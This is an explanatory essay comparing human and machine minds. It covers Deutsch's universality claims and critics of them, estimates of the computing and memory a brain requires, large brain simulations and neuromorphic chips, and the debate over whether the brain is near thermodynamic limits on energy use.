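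| People can borrow as much speed and memory as machines have | No | Engineering |
| The human program can create and understand any explanation | No | Possibly nothing |
| People leave memory and special modules unused | No | Neuroscience |
| Most differences in human ability come from software | No | Psychology and genetics |

Deutsch supports his claim about explanations with an analogy to number systems, according to *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity*. The ancient Greek system could not represent numbers beyond a certain size, whereas Hindu-Arabic numerals can represent any number because the same ten digits and place-value rule work at every size. Deutsch thinks that people made a similar jump in their ability to explain things, and that other animals have no such ability. He cites the psychologist Richard Byrne's evidence that apes can copy complicated behaviour without understanding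 why each action is needed. The reviewer concedes that nobody knows whether chimpanzees with unlimited time could work out mathematics.

Patel doubted that creativity is all or nothing. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a countertop and jump on the handle, which looks like guessing at an explanation and testing it. If a cat can have limited creativity, people's creativity might also be limited, with a higher ceiling. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a sophisticated inborn program. A wolf chasing a rabbit dodges trees it has never seen, and another wolf with the same program would do the same in the same place. Deutsch regards telling a story round a campfire as creative, although it takes a less elaborate program than the chase.

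The reply explains how an animal could open a door without creativity, but it doesn't rule out that creativity comes in degrees. Deutsch concedes that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He argues that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why. That is fair, but anyone who says that no explanation is beyond us should also explain why.

### Knowledge that speed does not supply

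Deutsch's argument is stronger when he says that a universal machine knows almost nothing to begin with. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that a universal machine able to solve physics problems and change a baby's diaper was possible only in theory. Deutsch answered that such a machine would mainly lack knowledge. Once computers are large enough, the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program.

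His example is the search for better ways to generate electricity. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that one answer lay in the uranium atom. Suppose that engineers had built a machine that year and limited it to the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant. If those did not include uranium, the machine would never have invented nuclear power. More speed would only have brought it sooner to the end of the ideas open to it. (Deutsch and Pinker also agreed that experiments would hold back even a very fast thinker.)

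Speed would not overcome the limits of evolution either. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), a conversation with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch pointed out that evolution has to work through small changes, each of which must produce a viable organism. It cannot produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because large impacts are millions of years apart and so exert no steady pressure on genes. Faster breeding would only put more generations between impacts. An engineer can propose an asteroid-deflection system in a sentence and find its flaws before building anything.

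A mind that can revise its own ideas differs from the machine of 1900. Deutsch thinks that people can do this without limit and that current AI cannot. In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin distinguish AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could think about anything a person can. Deutsch holds that progress in one is not progress in the other.

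In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked David Deutsch about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had reached the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved a famous problem about fluid flow, as Kakaes reports in *Transformation*. This and other AI-written proofs from that autumn count against Deutsch's view because they are new knowledge, but Altman's test also includes choosing an important problem.

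### Unused capacity

Deutsch's guess about apes goes further than universality requires. He told Patel that someone could probably install a human mind in an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons, though he thought it would be highly immoral to create a person with such deficient hardware. An ape has far less memory than a person and lacks our specialised modules, but Deutsch said that people don't fully use either. For example, he could play the piano and drive a car, but he wasn't using those skills during the interview.

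The example is weak because it shows only that people do not use all their knowledge at once. Deutsch would still have needed his ability to drive on the way home. Given the size of a chimpanzee's brain, his guess implies that a human mind could manage with less than a third of its brain tissue. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so it would be odd if evolution had kept that much tissue for no purpose.

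Deutsch's own theory suggests a purpose for a large memory. According to *Book Review*, he thinks creativity first evolved to help people acquire the ideas of their culture, at a time when almost nobody was inventing anything. Learning a whole culture must take a good deal of memory.

History gives better evidence that capacity can go to waste. People a thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today. Deutsch told Naval that only creativity can explain why Manhattan looks so different now. The hardware hardly changed, so the difference must lie in what people knew, how they worked together and how many of them there were. Better hardware might still have helped, but people evidently could make a great deal of progress without it.

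### Ideas that protect themselves from criticism

If people had the brains for progress all along, a lack of brainpower doesn't explain why most societies changed so little. Deutsch (2023) blames ideas that survive by disabling their holders' ability to criticise them. He wrote the essay, *The Evolution of Culture*, in 1994 and later reworked it for *The Beginning of Infinity*.

The essay builds on the biologist Richard Dawkins's concept of a meme, an idea that people pass to one another and that affects how they behave. Memes compete as genes do, and the winners need not benefit anyone. Suppose a bird species would be most numerous if every bird nested in April. A gene for nesting in March could still spread, because early nesters would take the best sites, even though the species would end up with fewer birds. Similarly, an idea can spread through a society because of what it makes people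 do, even if it harms them.

People can examine an idea and reject it, which they cannot do with a gene. Deutsch thinks an idea can survive this scrutiny for many generations in two ways. A rational meme lasts because people with different aims keep finding it useful, which usually means it contains some deep truth. An anti-rational meme lasts because it leaves people unable to question it.

Rational memes tend to change the societies that hold them. People who understand that a certain fruit is poisonous may use it against their enemies, take small doses for pleasure or discover a medicine. A taboo against eating the fruit would protect them just as well without giving them any of these ideas. A society that never changes must therefore pass on even its useful truths in ways that hide the reasons for them.

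Deutsch thinks such societies prevent dissent mainly by damaging children's creativity, so that few dissenting ideas occur to anyone. Punishing dissent is secondary. The damage must also be specific enough to make the children treat their own children the same way. For instance, adults used to lie to children about sex in a way that caused shame and guilt, and when those children grew up, the shame made them tell the same lies. Similarly, some parents who have lost their religious beliefs still give their children a religious education.

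This is the clearest case of corrupted software in a human mind, because the fault disables the process that would normally repair it. Deutsch says that people test thousands of ideas in imagination for each one they try in practice. A person who thought a thousand times faster could test a thousand times as many but would still never test the forbidden one, and extra memory would not change that.

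The theory is supported more by examples than by measurements. Deutsch reasons that if anyone in a static society had thought of a better tool, the idea would have spread and led to others, so hardly anyone can have thought of one. But a small population might lose a good idea when its inventor died, and hungry people might not risk a harvest on an experiment. Either could keep a society static without any damage to children's minds. Deutsch believes the damage comes from making children do things against their will, though he says his argument does not depend on this. People also sometimes abandon the beliefs they grew up with, so the protection of those beliefs is imperfect, and extra time to think might help.

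### Literacy and twins

Patel challenged Deutsch's claim that every human mind can explain anything. In an American literacy survey, 21 to 24% of adults scored at the lowest level, where people cannot reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch said yes, except for those with brain damage. He thought a problem affecting 24% of the population had to lie in software, and that fixing it takes more than a wish to learn. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He thought people who cannot read a driving licence belong, in effect, to a different culture, and would have to learn many other features of ours.

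The migrants do show that people can learn much more than seemed likely, but the reply could explain away any failure. If someone studies for years and still doesn't understand quantum computing, Deutsch can say that they didn't want it enough or that their existing ideas weren't ready. According to *Book Review*, he holds that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts, and this reply is easy to vary.

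Patel's other evidence came from identical twins adopted at birth by different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about the same as between one person's scores on two different days. If adoption agencies placed the twins at random, that figure would mean genes account for about 80% of the variation in scores. He added that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation.

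Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that twin studies cannot control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond unconsciously to something in the child's appearance. Identical twins look alike, so they could receive similar treatment in different homes. Patel objected that this requires a trait that parents everywhere respond to but researchers have failed to find. Deutsch's suggestion would at least be testable, because unrelated children who shared the trait should also have similar scores.

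Deutsch made a better point earlier in the interview, when he said that software can be genetic too. For example, genes could give a child a tendency to enjoy puzzles, and years of practice would make the child better at them. So even if IQ is largely inherited, people with different IQs need not differ in speed or memory. But the twin results don't show that the difference is in software either, and the figure for skull size gives some support to the hardware explanation. If modest differences between healthy brains do affect how well people think, extra hardware may matter more than Deutsch allows.

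### Borrowing speed and memory

Patel also disputed that people can expand the speed and memory of their brains easily and without limit, but the two never returned to the subject. That claim may be the weakest step in Deutsch's argument. People have used paper to extend their memory for thousands of years and computers to extend their speed for decades, but these aids stay outside the brain, and people still have to take in whatever they want to think about.

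In 1993 Vinge thought that a direct link between a computer and the brain could feasibly carry 100 bits a second, and that this would greatly help stroke victims. Connecting to the optic nerve might provide about a million bits a second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Even at that rate, sending the contents of a Rubin chip's memory into a brain would take 27 days, while the chip can read them in 15 milliseconds.

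Amdahl's law limits how much speed a person could gain from add-ons to the brain. If a tenth of the steps in a chain of thought still had to pass through neurons, no add-on could make the whole chain more than ten times faster. To match a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, a person would have to replace nearly all of the brain's slow steps, perhaps by becoming an emulation. Deutsch would see no objection in principle, since the emulation would be running the same program. But the emulation would itself be a machine, and people with ordinary brains still couldn't keep up.

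### When a difference in speed becomes a difference in kind

Häggström thinks Deutsch has lost touch with the real world. People have plenty of cognitive shortcomings now, whatever they could achieve in principle, and nothing in Deutsch's theory rules out machines capable of exterminating them. Such machines and people would surely be unequal in one important sense, military power. Häggström says Deutsch's reasoning implies that Häggström himself, as a universal explainer, could not lose at chess to the world-class player Magnus Carlsen.

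One of Deutsch's defenders objected in the comments that Deutsch never denied that humanity could be wiped out. That seems right, and Häggström could lose to Carlsen at chess and still understand every move when someone explained it afterwards. But Deutsch did write that people and AIs would be equal "in every important sense", and the chess game is a good answer to that, because a player has to find the move before the clock runs out.

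Even understanding takes time. Deutsch told Patel that people could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. He counts this as a limit of speed and memory, so it does not affect his claim about what people can understand. But reading a billion-page explanation at a page a minute, without sleep, would take 1,900 years, even if every page were perfectly clear. A mind that ran a million times faster would finish in about 17 hours. The difference is only quantitative, but a human reader would die long before finishing.

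A computer could check a billion-page proof and confirm that the theorem was true, while nobody knew why. A shorter summary would help only if it kept the reasons. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. By that standard, the fast mind would understand something that people did not, even though they could follow each step.

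Much therefore depends on whether any important explanations are too long for people to think through. Physics seems to favour Deutsch, since its best theories explain an enormous range of facts and fit into textbooks. But those are the theories people managed to find, and they could not have found one that was too long for them.

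## The case that brain tissue is hard to replace

Deutsch allows that hardware limits a mind's speed and memory. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks those limits defeat most plans for human-like machines. In his 2017 essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, he points out that no real computer has the unlimited time and memory that universality assumes. Kelly argues that once time matters, two systems can think alike only if they run on the same kind of substrate, so very human-like thought needs something very like human tissue.

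Ions flow through a neuron's membrane without anything having to calculate where they go, but a computer simulating the neuron has to calculate every detail it includes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an estimate that tracking the random behaviour of single molecules throughout a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s. Supplying that would take about 3 × 10^26 Rubin chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms cover a few microseconds at best, while a channel in a neuron's membrane can take milliseconds to open or close. If thought depended on that much detail, universality would still be true, but it would have no practical use.

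Kelly also predicts that if engineers grew artificial brains from human neurons, these would think more like us. But he argues that the closer the tissue came to a real brain, the more financial sense it would make to have a child instead, which takes nine months.

Researchers already grow small clumps of brain tissue, called organoids, and try to compute with them. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) describes a test in which organoids learned, after four passes through the training data, to predict a chaotic system about as well as a conventional neural network. The network needed 50 passes, though its target was to beat the organoids, not just come close to them. Brain tissue may well learn quickly, but so far it works well only inside an animal. An organoid has only about 100,000 cells, roughly a millionth of the number of neurons in a brain. It has no blood supply,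 so its cells start to die, and it lasts between 100 days and a little over 15 months. No two organoids turn out alike.

Kelly's conclusion goes further than his premise. Limits on time and memory mean that a different substrate might be too slow, not that it must be. An ordinary phone can run games from 1980s consoles at full speed because its chip, though very different from theirs, is much faster. Whether a computer could do the same for a brain depends on how much computing the brain's work takes and how much the computer can supply, which evidence can help to establish.

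### Does a lifetime of experience fit in a brain?

A more recent argument compares the brain's storage capacity with the information in a lifetime of experience. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, estimates that it takes 200,000 bits to describe everything a person senses in one moment. At 15 moments a second, a life of 100 years contains 47 billion moments, or 9.46 × 10^15 bits. Knight then estimates the brain's capacity at 2.8 × 10^15 bits by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse. By these estimates, storing a lifetime of experience would take 3.4 times the brain's capacity.

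Nobody remembers every moment, so Knight's argument relies on the premise that a conscious state depends on everything that came before it. For example, a sip of red wine is unremarkable if you have been drinking red but surprising if you have been drinking white, so the taste alone does not determine the experience. He concludes that specifying any conscious moment takes the full 200,000 bits for every earlier moment, even those the person has forgotten.

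The wine example shows that experience depends on the past, but something can depend on its entire past without containing a record of it. A bank balance depends on every deposit and withdrawal since the account opened, yet it fits in a few digits. Similarly, changing any one of 47 billion single-digit numbers changes their total, but the total never needs more than 39 bits. A brain has to store only the effects the past still has. If two different pasts would leave a person in exactly the same state, the brain doesn't need separate records of them. Knight would have to show that different pasts almost never lead to the same state.

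Knight's result also depends on treating the senses differently. He cuts his estimates for sight and hearing by a factor of ten to allow for redundancy, but not his estimate for touch, which supplies three-quarters of the 200,000 bits. The same cut for touch would bring the lifetime total down to about 1.9 × 10^15 bits, which fits. And the argument is about conscious experience, so even if it were sound, a digital machine might still do everything a person can.

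### Rivals and copies

Kelly's critics mostly replied that a machine doesn't need to think like a person. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a Princeton University blog, points out that superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's claims were true, because a machine "only needs to outperform us". Kelly had also argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. The post responds that playing centre field in baseball also takes several skills, yet every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's writer at all of them.

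A reader objected in the comments that people who call such a machine intelligent are changing the rules, since its intelligence would work differently from ours. That is a fair complaint about the word "intelligent", but it matters less if someone chooses the tasks in advance, because whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on what wrote it.

The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* concedes more to Kelly. It accepts that people might always do human-style reasoning more efficiently than silicon could, and that copying a brain with all its noise and redundancy would probably be wasteful. But it argues that there is no good reason to assume this inefficiency is insurmountable, since nobody needs a perfect copy. A brain also uses some of its capacity for things besides solving problems, such as keeping an animal alive and on good terms with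 its group, and a machine could put that capacity to other uses.

Kelly would agree with much of this. He expects machines to surpass people in many kinds of thinking, and he regards their strangeness as their main benefit. But he denies that any single machine will do everything better than we do. His argument about tissue is therefore that human thought can't be copied easily, and it has little force against a machine that works differently.

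### How much computing would be enough

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task the brain can do, assuming that someone had written the right software. He compares this to studying an old bridge before building a new one. Counting the old bridge's bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

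- Work out the computing needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another.
- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Calculate a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must give off.
- Measure how much information moves around the brain, and compare that with computers.

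He relies mainly on modelling the signals. For synapses, the calculation is

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike.

Carlsmith assumes the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and its neurons average 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. The rate is this low partly because faster firing would use more energy than the brain gets. The low estimate for each spike that reaches a synapse is one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the next cell. The high estimate is 100 operations, which leaves room to model how the effect of a spike builds up and fades, and for processes that researchers have missed. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high ones give 10^17.

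A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The simplest models in common use need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and a classic model that simulates ion currents needs about 1.2 million. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 4 × 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which doesn't raise the top of the range. Carlsmith finds it plausible that learning would fit in the range too. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, and puts the probability that they require more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

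The other methods give Carlsmith weaker evidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs 10^14 calculations a second, but the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. AI Impacts estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from the brain's internal communication, but Carlsmith did not check that estimate in detail.

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is wide because the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, the firing rate by another ten, and the computation per spike by a hundred. How much detail a model of the brain needs could make an even bigger difference. Some artificial networks that predict the firing of a single real or simulated neuron use between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate per neuron, a whole brain would need 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s. But imitating a cell closely may take more computation than doing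 the cell's job, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes more computation than adding two numbers.

Experts also disagree about the burden of proof. Some start with simple models and want evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence that any of it can be left out. Neuroscientists don't yet know enough to settle the disagreement. Researchers have had a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. In a study he describes, two researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods did not reveal how it processed information.

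One current AI chip does enough arithmetic for most of Carlsmith's range. The chip he used for comparison in 2020 ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of his central figure. Rubin reaches 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s at low precision, which is 35 times his central figure and about a third of the top of his range.

A single Rubin chip does not have nearly enough memory to store the strengths of all the brain's synapses. Even at one byte per synapse, they would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would fill the main memory of 350 to 3,500 chips. Carlsmith deliberately left memory out of his estimate and warned that it could be just as important.

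Copying a brain should take more computation than matching its results. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a moderately detailed model of a human brain in real time would take a cluster close in size to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at the time. The estimate is this high partly because their standard method updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude.

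### Simulated brains

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest brain simulation so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 24 quadrillion FLOP/s, only about 1% of the peak capacity of the 18,432 nodes it ran on. Spikes are hard to deliver efficiently because they are tiny messages with scattered destinations, and supercomputers are much better at moving large blocks of data. The average message was 357 bytes, and the researchers calculate that sending messages of this size one at a time would use only about 4% of a network link's capacity.

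The program can also save memory by recalculating synapses when it needs them instead of storing them. This works because it generates the connections by a fixed rule, guided by brain scans. But synapses in a living brain hold what that brain has learned, which no rule could regenerate.

An earlier human-scale model, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Its builders tuned it until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures, and the correlation across the cortex reached 0.75. But each point in such a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so a model can match the scan without simulating individual neurons correctly.

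Researchers in Japan and the United States simulated a smaller brain in much more detail. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and calculates voltages along the cell's branches. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told the news site GeekWire that even much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

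Arkhipov also stressed that a simulation can be feasible without being complete or accurate. The model cannot rewire itself, so it cannot learn as a mouse does. It also lacks neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and receives only a rough approximation of what a mouse sees and feels.

The fruit fly is a better test of whether a copy works, because researchers have its actual wiring. An adult fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. One GPU can simulate a nervous system of that size, so raw computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. In 2025 another team published a wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. A wiring map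 doesn't give the strength of each connection or the chemistry of each cell, so modellers have to infer both.

### Brain-like chips

Engineers can also build circuits that behave like neurons, which avoids much of the calculation. In the BrainScaleS chips from Heidelberg University, the voltage in an analogue circuit rises and falls like the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The circuit is small and charges quickly, so it runs about 1,000 times faster than a neuron. The chips can adjust their synapses as they run, which allows some simple kinds of learning.

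BrainScaleS poses a difficulty for Kelly's argument because it resembles a neuron in its electrical behaviour but not in its material, and it is much faster than tissue. But the current chip has only 512 neurons. Matching the number in a human brain would take 168 million chips, and connecting them without losing the speed would be very difficult.

Intel's Hala Point is a much larger machine. It is digital, and its circuits do most of their work only when a spike arrives. It has capacity for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel says it can run them all at 20 times the speed of a brain. That is an average of only 111 synapses per neuron, compared with around 7,000 in the human cortex. The machine does not contain a model of any animal's brain.

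| System | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with real time | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | 131,000 | About 1,000 times faster | Spiking, simple learning | Most cell chemistry, any whole brain |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 20 times faster at full size | Spiking in simplified neurons | Most cell chemistry, any animal's wiring |
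| Fly brain models | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Small enough for one GPU | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits | Most learning and neuromodulation |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | 32 times slower | Spiking, voltages inside each neuron | Learning, neuromodulators, detailed senses |
| Human-scale model on 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 times slower | Patterns in brain scans | A real person's wiring, most cell chemistry |

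The fast systems in the table are small or highly simplified, and the large simulations of mammal brains are slow. Kelly is right about today's machines, because nobody can run a detailed copy of a mammal's brain at the speed of the original. But better hardware and software can remove slowdowns of 32 to 119 times. The chemistry these simulations leave out is a more serious problem, since adding it could make a simulation slightly slower or hopelessly slow, depending on how much of it matters.

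### Doing the work without the neurons

Language models avoid this problem because they don't copy neurons. A unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. It has no spikes, membrane or neuromodulators.

In 2020 Carlsmith gave three examples of tasks that a human brain can do: solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a scientific paper within a week, and getting a perfect score in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for students. Language models now write complex software, and their proofs include the fluid-flow result, which mathematicians had failed to reach for decades and which is far harder than anything in a student competition. None of this required anyone to work out which details of a neuron matter.

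A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 200 billion operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. At 50 tokens a second, that is 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Larger models and longer texts need more, and writing is only part of what a brain does, so this does not prove that his low estimate is right. But if so little computing can produce work of this quality, it would be surprising if the brain's other tasks needed a billion times more.

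Running a model also takes much less computing than creating it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition program whose training took a billion times as much computing as recognising one image. Language models depend on brain tissue too, because they learn mostly from what people have written. Their success shows that silicon can do a great deal of intellectual work once human brains have supplied the examples, but it is weaker evidence that silicon could have done that work without those examples.

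Kelly could reasonably say that language models are the alien minds he predicted. But these models don't help someone who wants to preserve a particular person, because that person's memories lie in the synapses of one brain and perhaps partly in the chemistry of its cells. To preserve the person, a machine would have to copy that brain closely enough to keep the memories, and nobody yet knows how close that is.

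## How close the brain is to the physical limits on energy

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and much of the argument that it is hard to beat depends on that figure. If 20 watts is close to the minimum power needed to do the brain's work, a machine can outperform the brain only by using more power and taking up more space. If the minimum is far lower, much better hardware is possible.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the brain is close to the practical limit, but Yudkowsky has said that it falls short by a factor of about a million. Cannell estimates that a gap that large would allow perhaps two decades of hardware progress after machines matched the brain. If the gap is small, as he argues, matching the brain will use up most of the improvement left in conventional hardware.

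### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat. A one-bit memory holds a 0 or a 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, falls by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at absolute temperature T by Q/T, so the least energy that erasing a bit can turn into heat is

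E = kT ln 2.

*Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry, calls the principle somewhat disputed. Whitelam (2023), in *Nonequilibrium formulation of varying-temperature bit erasure*, says the principle applies only to erasure at a fixed temperature, a condition the brain very nearly meets.

At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. On Olin-Ammentorp's figures, the brain has between 70 and 700 trillion synaptic events a second, so each one uses enough energy to erase between 10 million and 100 million bits. The brain would be extremely wasteful if each event did only the equivalent of erasing one bit, so the argument about its efficiency is mostly about how much computation a synapse does.

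### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks the Landauer limit is far too low for a computer that has to work reliably. An energy barrier keeps a stored bit from flipping, but the random jostling of atoms can push the bit over it with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. A barrier at the Landauer limit gives an error rate of 50%, which makes the bit useless. At one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or 54 times the limit), the probability falls below one in ten quadrillion. Cannell therefore allows about one electronvolt for a reliable bit and a tenth of that where errors do little harm.

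Cannell also argues that a synapse does much more than flip a bit, because it multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. It does this in analogue form, representing the result by a number of charged particles. That number varies at random by about its own square root, so a synapse needs about 65,000 (256²) particles to tell 256 levels apart, the precision of an 8-bit number. Cannell puts the figure at about 100,000, and points out that roughly this many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane in a typical transmission. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, they require half a million times the Landauer limit. He estimates that all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

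The wiring needs about as much energy again. Cannell assumes that moving a reliable bit takes one electronvolt per nanometre. At 10 bits a second in each fibre, he gets about 1 watt for the whole brain, which implies a million kilometres of fibres. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) reports that the brain spends most of its energy on communication between neurons rather than on computation. Cannell concludes that a brain of this size is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

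The estimate for synapses depends heavily on the assumed precision, because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles. Olin-Ammentorp uses a measured value of 4.7 bits per synapse, which would take only about 700 particles and cut the minimum energy by a factor of 100. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but says that the most precise ones use most of the energy. If those synapses turn out to be rare, his conclusion depends mainly on the wiring.

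### Erasing less

The best-known reply is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, who accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but argues that not all the energy in the barrier has to become heat. A well-designed device could recover most of it when erasing the bit, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes.

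The energy needed to erase a bit reliably depends on how the device erases it. Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues showed in *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) that reliable erasure takes far more energy than the Landauer limit if the sequence of control steps is the same forwards and backwards in time. A method whose steps are not symmetrical in this way might use less. DaemonicSigil later calculated that a device could erase a bit very reliably using about kT of energy, and concluded that Cannell's much higher figure is not a universal limit. Cannell did not accept this.

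DaemonicSigil also objects that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and then discarding them erases at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts of energy. Cannell's synapse uses tens of thousands of times as much. Cannell answers that a real digital circuit for this job has at least 10,000 transistors and discards intermediate results at every stage. Reaching 0.3 electronvolts would require a reversible computer, which rarely has to erase anything because it keeps enough information to run each step backwards.

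Nobody has built a practical reversible computer. Cannell expects such machines to be big, slow and very sensitive to noise, since small errors build up unless the machine corrects them, and correcting an error means erasing a bit. He still thinks they could eventually become more energy-efficient than the brain.

The two sides nearly agreed on this point. Cannell had meant his claim to cover only conventional computers, which erase information as they work, as brains and all current chips do. When a commenter complained that he often left out this qualification, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". The narrower claim is still interesting, but it means that engineers would need a kind of computer they don't yet know how to make in order to do much better than a brain, not that physics forbids it.

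### What does a synapse need to do?

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), the researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for careful checks of Cannell's physics. Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion there that a neuron releases about 10,000 molecules to send one signal across a synapse and later has to pump them back, while thousands of ions enter through the cell's membrane and have to be pumped out again. He could not see how such a system could be anywhere near the most efficient possible way to think.

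Cannell replied that the synapse also stores its own strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, and that a digital circuit doing all this would need a similar number of parts. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why so many molecules were needed. Cannell's argument from random variation does explain it if the brain needs 8-bit synapses. We can't determine from thermodynamics whether it does, because that depends on how brains compute.

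Another commenter thought that Cannell had confused the work needed to simulate a synapse with the work a synapse does. Cannell replied that the same complaint applies to GPUs, which often waste much of their arithmetic, and that how well a program uses its hardware is a question about software. Separating hardware from software is reasonable, but it weakens Cannell's conclusion, because a brain could operate its synapses very efficiently and still think inefficiently if thinking does not require so many synaptic events.

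### The cost of wires

Moving a bit, unlike erasing one, requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell disagrees with DaemonicSigil about ordinary wires, but agrees that light in a fibre can carry information using very little energy. Cannell says, however, that optical parts are too big for most of the short connections on a chip.

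Cannell models a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long. Each segment copies its neighbour's bit and erases its own previous bit, so energy use rises with the length of the wire. The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) rejects this model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once, so the segments never hold different bits that would need to be erased.

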